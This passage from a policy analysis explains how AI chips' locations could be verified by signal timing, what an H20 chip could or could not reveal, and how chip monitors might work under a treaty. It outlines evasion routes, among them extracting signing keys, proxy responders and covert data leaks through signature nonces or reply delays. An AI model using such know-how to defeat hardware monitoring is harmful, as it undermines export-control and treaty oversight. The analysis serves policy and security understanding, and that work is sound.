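Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

*d* = 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres

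A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because even light would need more than 17 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from a policy research group, judges the method harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise.

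Real signals are slower than the limit. Light in a glass fibre covers only about 200 kilometres a millisecond, and network equipment adds further delay. If a chip is 600 kilometres from the server by cable and the equipment adds 2 milliseconds, the reply arrives after 8 milliseconds. That delay shows only that the chip is within 1,200 kilometres of the server.

CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Under the formula, that requires a reply in about 0.2 milliseconds, so the server has to be close to the chip. A server in Hanoi, about 140 kilometres from China, would need a reply within 0.9 milliseconds to confirm that a chip had not crossed the border.

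The method also depends on the key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a small device near the server to respond in the chip's place while the chip was used in China. Researchers have extracted similar keys from Intel and AMD processors. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline. The server would then detect only that the chip had stopped responding, and someone would have to look for it.

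CSET still found signal timing the most promising of the methods it compared. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. CSET recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

### Locating, reporting and disabling

In the dispute over the H20, both sides did not distinguish between three claims: that the chip could be located, that it could report other information, and that someone abroad could switch it off. The regulator raised tracking and shutdown in the same sentence, and Nvidia answered with a general denial of backdoors.

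The claim about location was the most plausible, because a timing check doesn't need a hidden circuit. IAPS had concluded in 2024 that software alone could probably do the check fairly cheaply, and Fleet Intelligence now does something similar. The regulator was therefore roughly right that the technology was mature. But such a check works only if the chip runs software that responds to a server, and nobody has published evidence that H20s ran such software without their owners' knowledge.

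A check that works as described reveals little about an individual chip. If an H20 sold legally in China responded to the server, its reply would show that the chip was in China and switched on. Even if the check were accurate to 32 kilometres, it could not distinguish a military building from an office block across the city. Regular replies from every chip would reveal more, because they would show how much computing power each region had and when new data centres began operating.

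The CAIS Action Fund, an American campaign group that supports the bill, says that location software would not show what the chips were computing, and that companies already collect more revealing data about power use and temperature. This is a reasonable answer to a buyer who trusts the software, but a suspicious one would point out that a channel carrying location replies might carry other data too.

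Some common signature methods, for example, include a random number that the signer chooses. A rigged chip could replace that number with about 32 bytes of secret data, which someone who knew the chip's key could read. If 100,000 chips each responded to one location check an hour, they could leak about 28 gigabytes a year. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 35 years, but a description of what each chip was doing would easily fit.

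Designers could close that gap with a signature method that allows only one valid answer to each number, but the chip could still encode data in tiny delays. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed prevents this by randomly changing the timing of messages, but a location check needs accurate timing. If the host delayed each reply by up to a millisecond, the chip would seem up to 150 kilometres further away.

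Disabling a chip requires a separate function, such as a circuit that stops the chip on command or when it doesn't receive regular permission. There is no public evidence that the H20 had one, but some American politicians want something close to it. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. A government that could refuse the licence could in effect switch the chip off.

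Nvidia's policy has also changed. In August 2025 it distinguished acceptable software, which customers could choose and manage, from controls they could not escape. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds, and according to Faisal it can track chips for American government audits. It is not a backdoor, because customers know they are running it, but a Chinese company could reasonably worry that a later update might add other functions to a location check it accepted this year.

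### A monitor from the other side

An AI treaty that relied on features inside chips would have the same problem. American companies design most of the leading chips, so a Chinese host might have to trust American equipment to report on its most sensitive data centres. If China switched to its own chips, the United States would have to trust monitoring features built by Chinese companies.

The Soviet Union also accepted an American machine at the gate of its Votkinsk plant, but it had helped write the rules for the machine and got its own inspectors into a plant in Utah in return. China would get nothing comparable from the Chip Security Act, because the act's purpose is to enforce an American ban that China never accepted. If Chinese officials first encountered location checks as a way to keep chips out of their country, they would have good reason to distrust similar equipment in a later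 treaty.

Publishing the monitor's design would let Chinese engineers look for unwanted functions, but they would also need to know that the factory had followed the design. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a circuit or altering the layout. A hidden function could also be anywhere in the chip, and Nvidia would be very reluctant to publish the whole chip's design.

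A host could take some finished chips apart, as the Soviet side could with the neutron detector it chose from a set of three. China can already do this with any H20 it has bought. If every chip had the same hidden circuit, one thorough examination might be enough to find it. But if only one chip in 1,000 had been altered, a sample of 50 would have a 5% chance of including one, and China would have to examine about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. An intelligence agency that knew which shipment was going to a military laboratory would need to alter only the chips in that shipment. Software installed later could also change what an unaltered chip does.

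If each host built the monitors for its own data centres, it would have little reason to fear a foreign backdoor. This solves certification but makes authentication much harder. A host that made the location device could keep a copy of its key and use it to answer location checks from anywhere. Cankaya's design for data centres avoids this problem by giving each side its own machines, though none of these would be inside the AI chip.

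The two countries could instead make the monitor together. Engineers from both would agree on the design, watch production and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Doing this for the AI chips themselves would mean sharing the technology that American export controls are meant to keep from China. One of the other two bills, the MATCH Act, would further restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines.

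A small monitor would be more realistic. It needs only a simple chip to sign a number and send it back, and an older factory could make one. But someone could move the AI chip and leave a separate monitor behind. The two sides would have to attach the monitor so that removing it destroyed the AI chip or left clear damage, and the host would worry that the attachment could also serve as an off switch. Inspectors could instead use seals and visit regularly to check them, but the host would have to let foreigners into the data centre.
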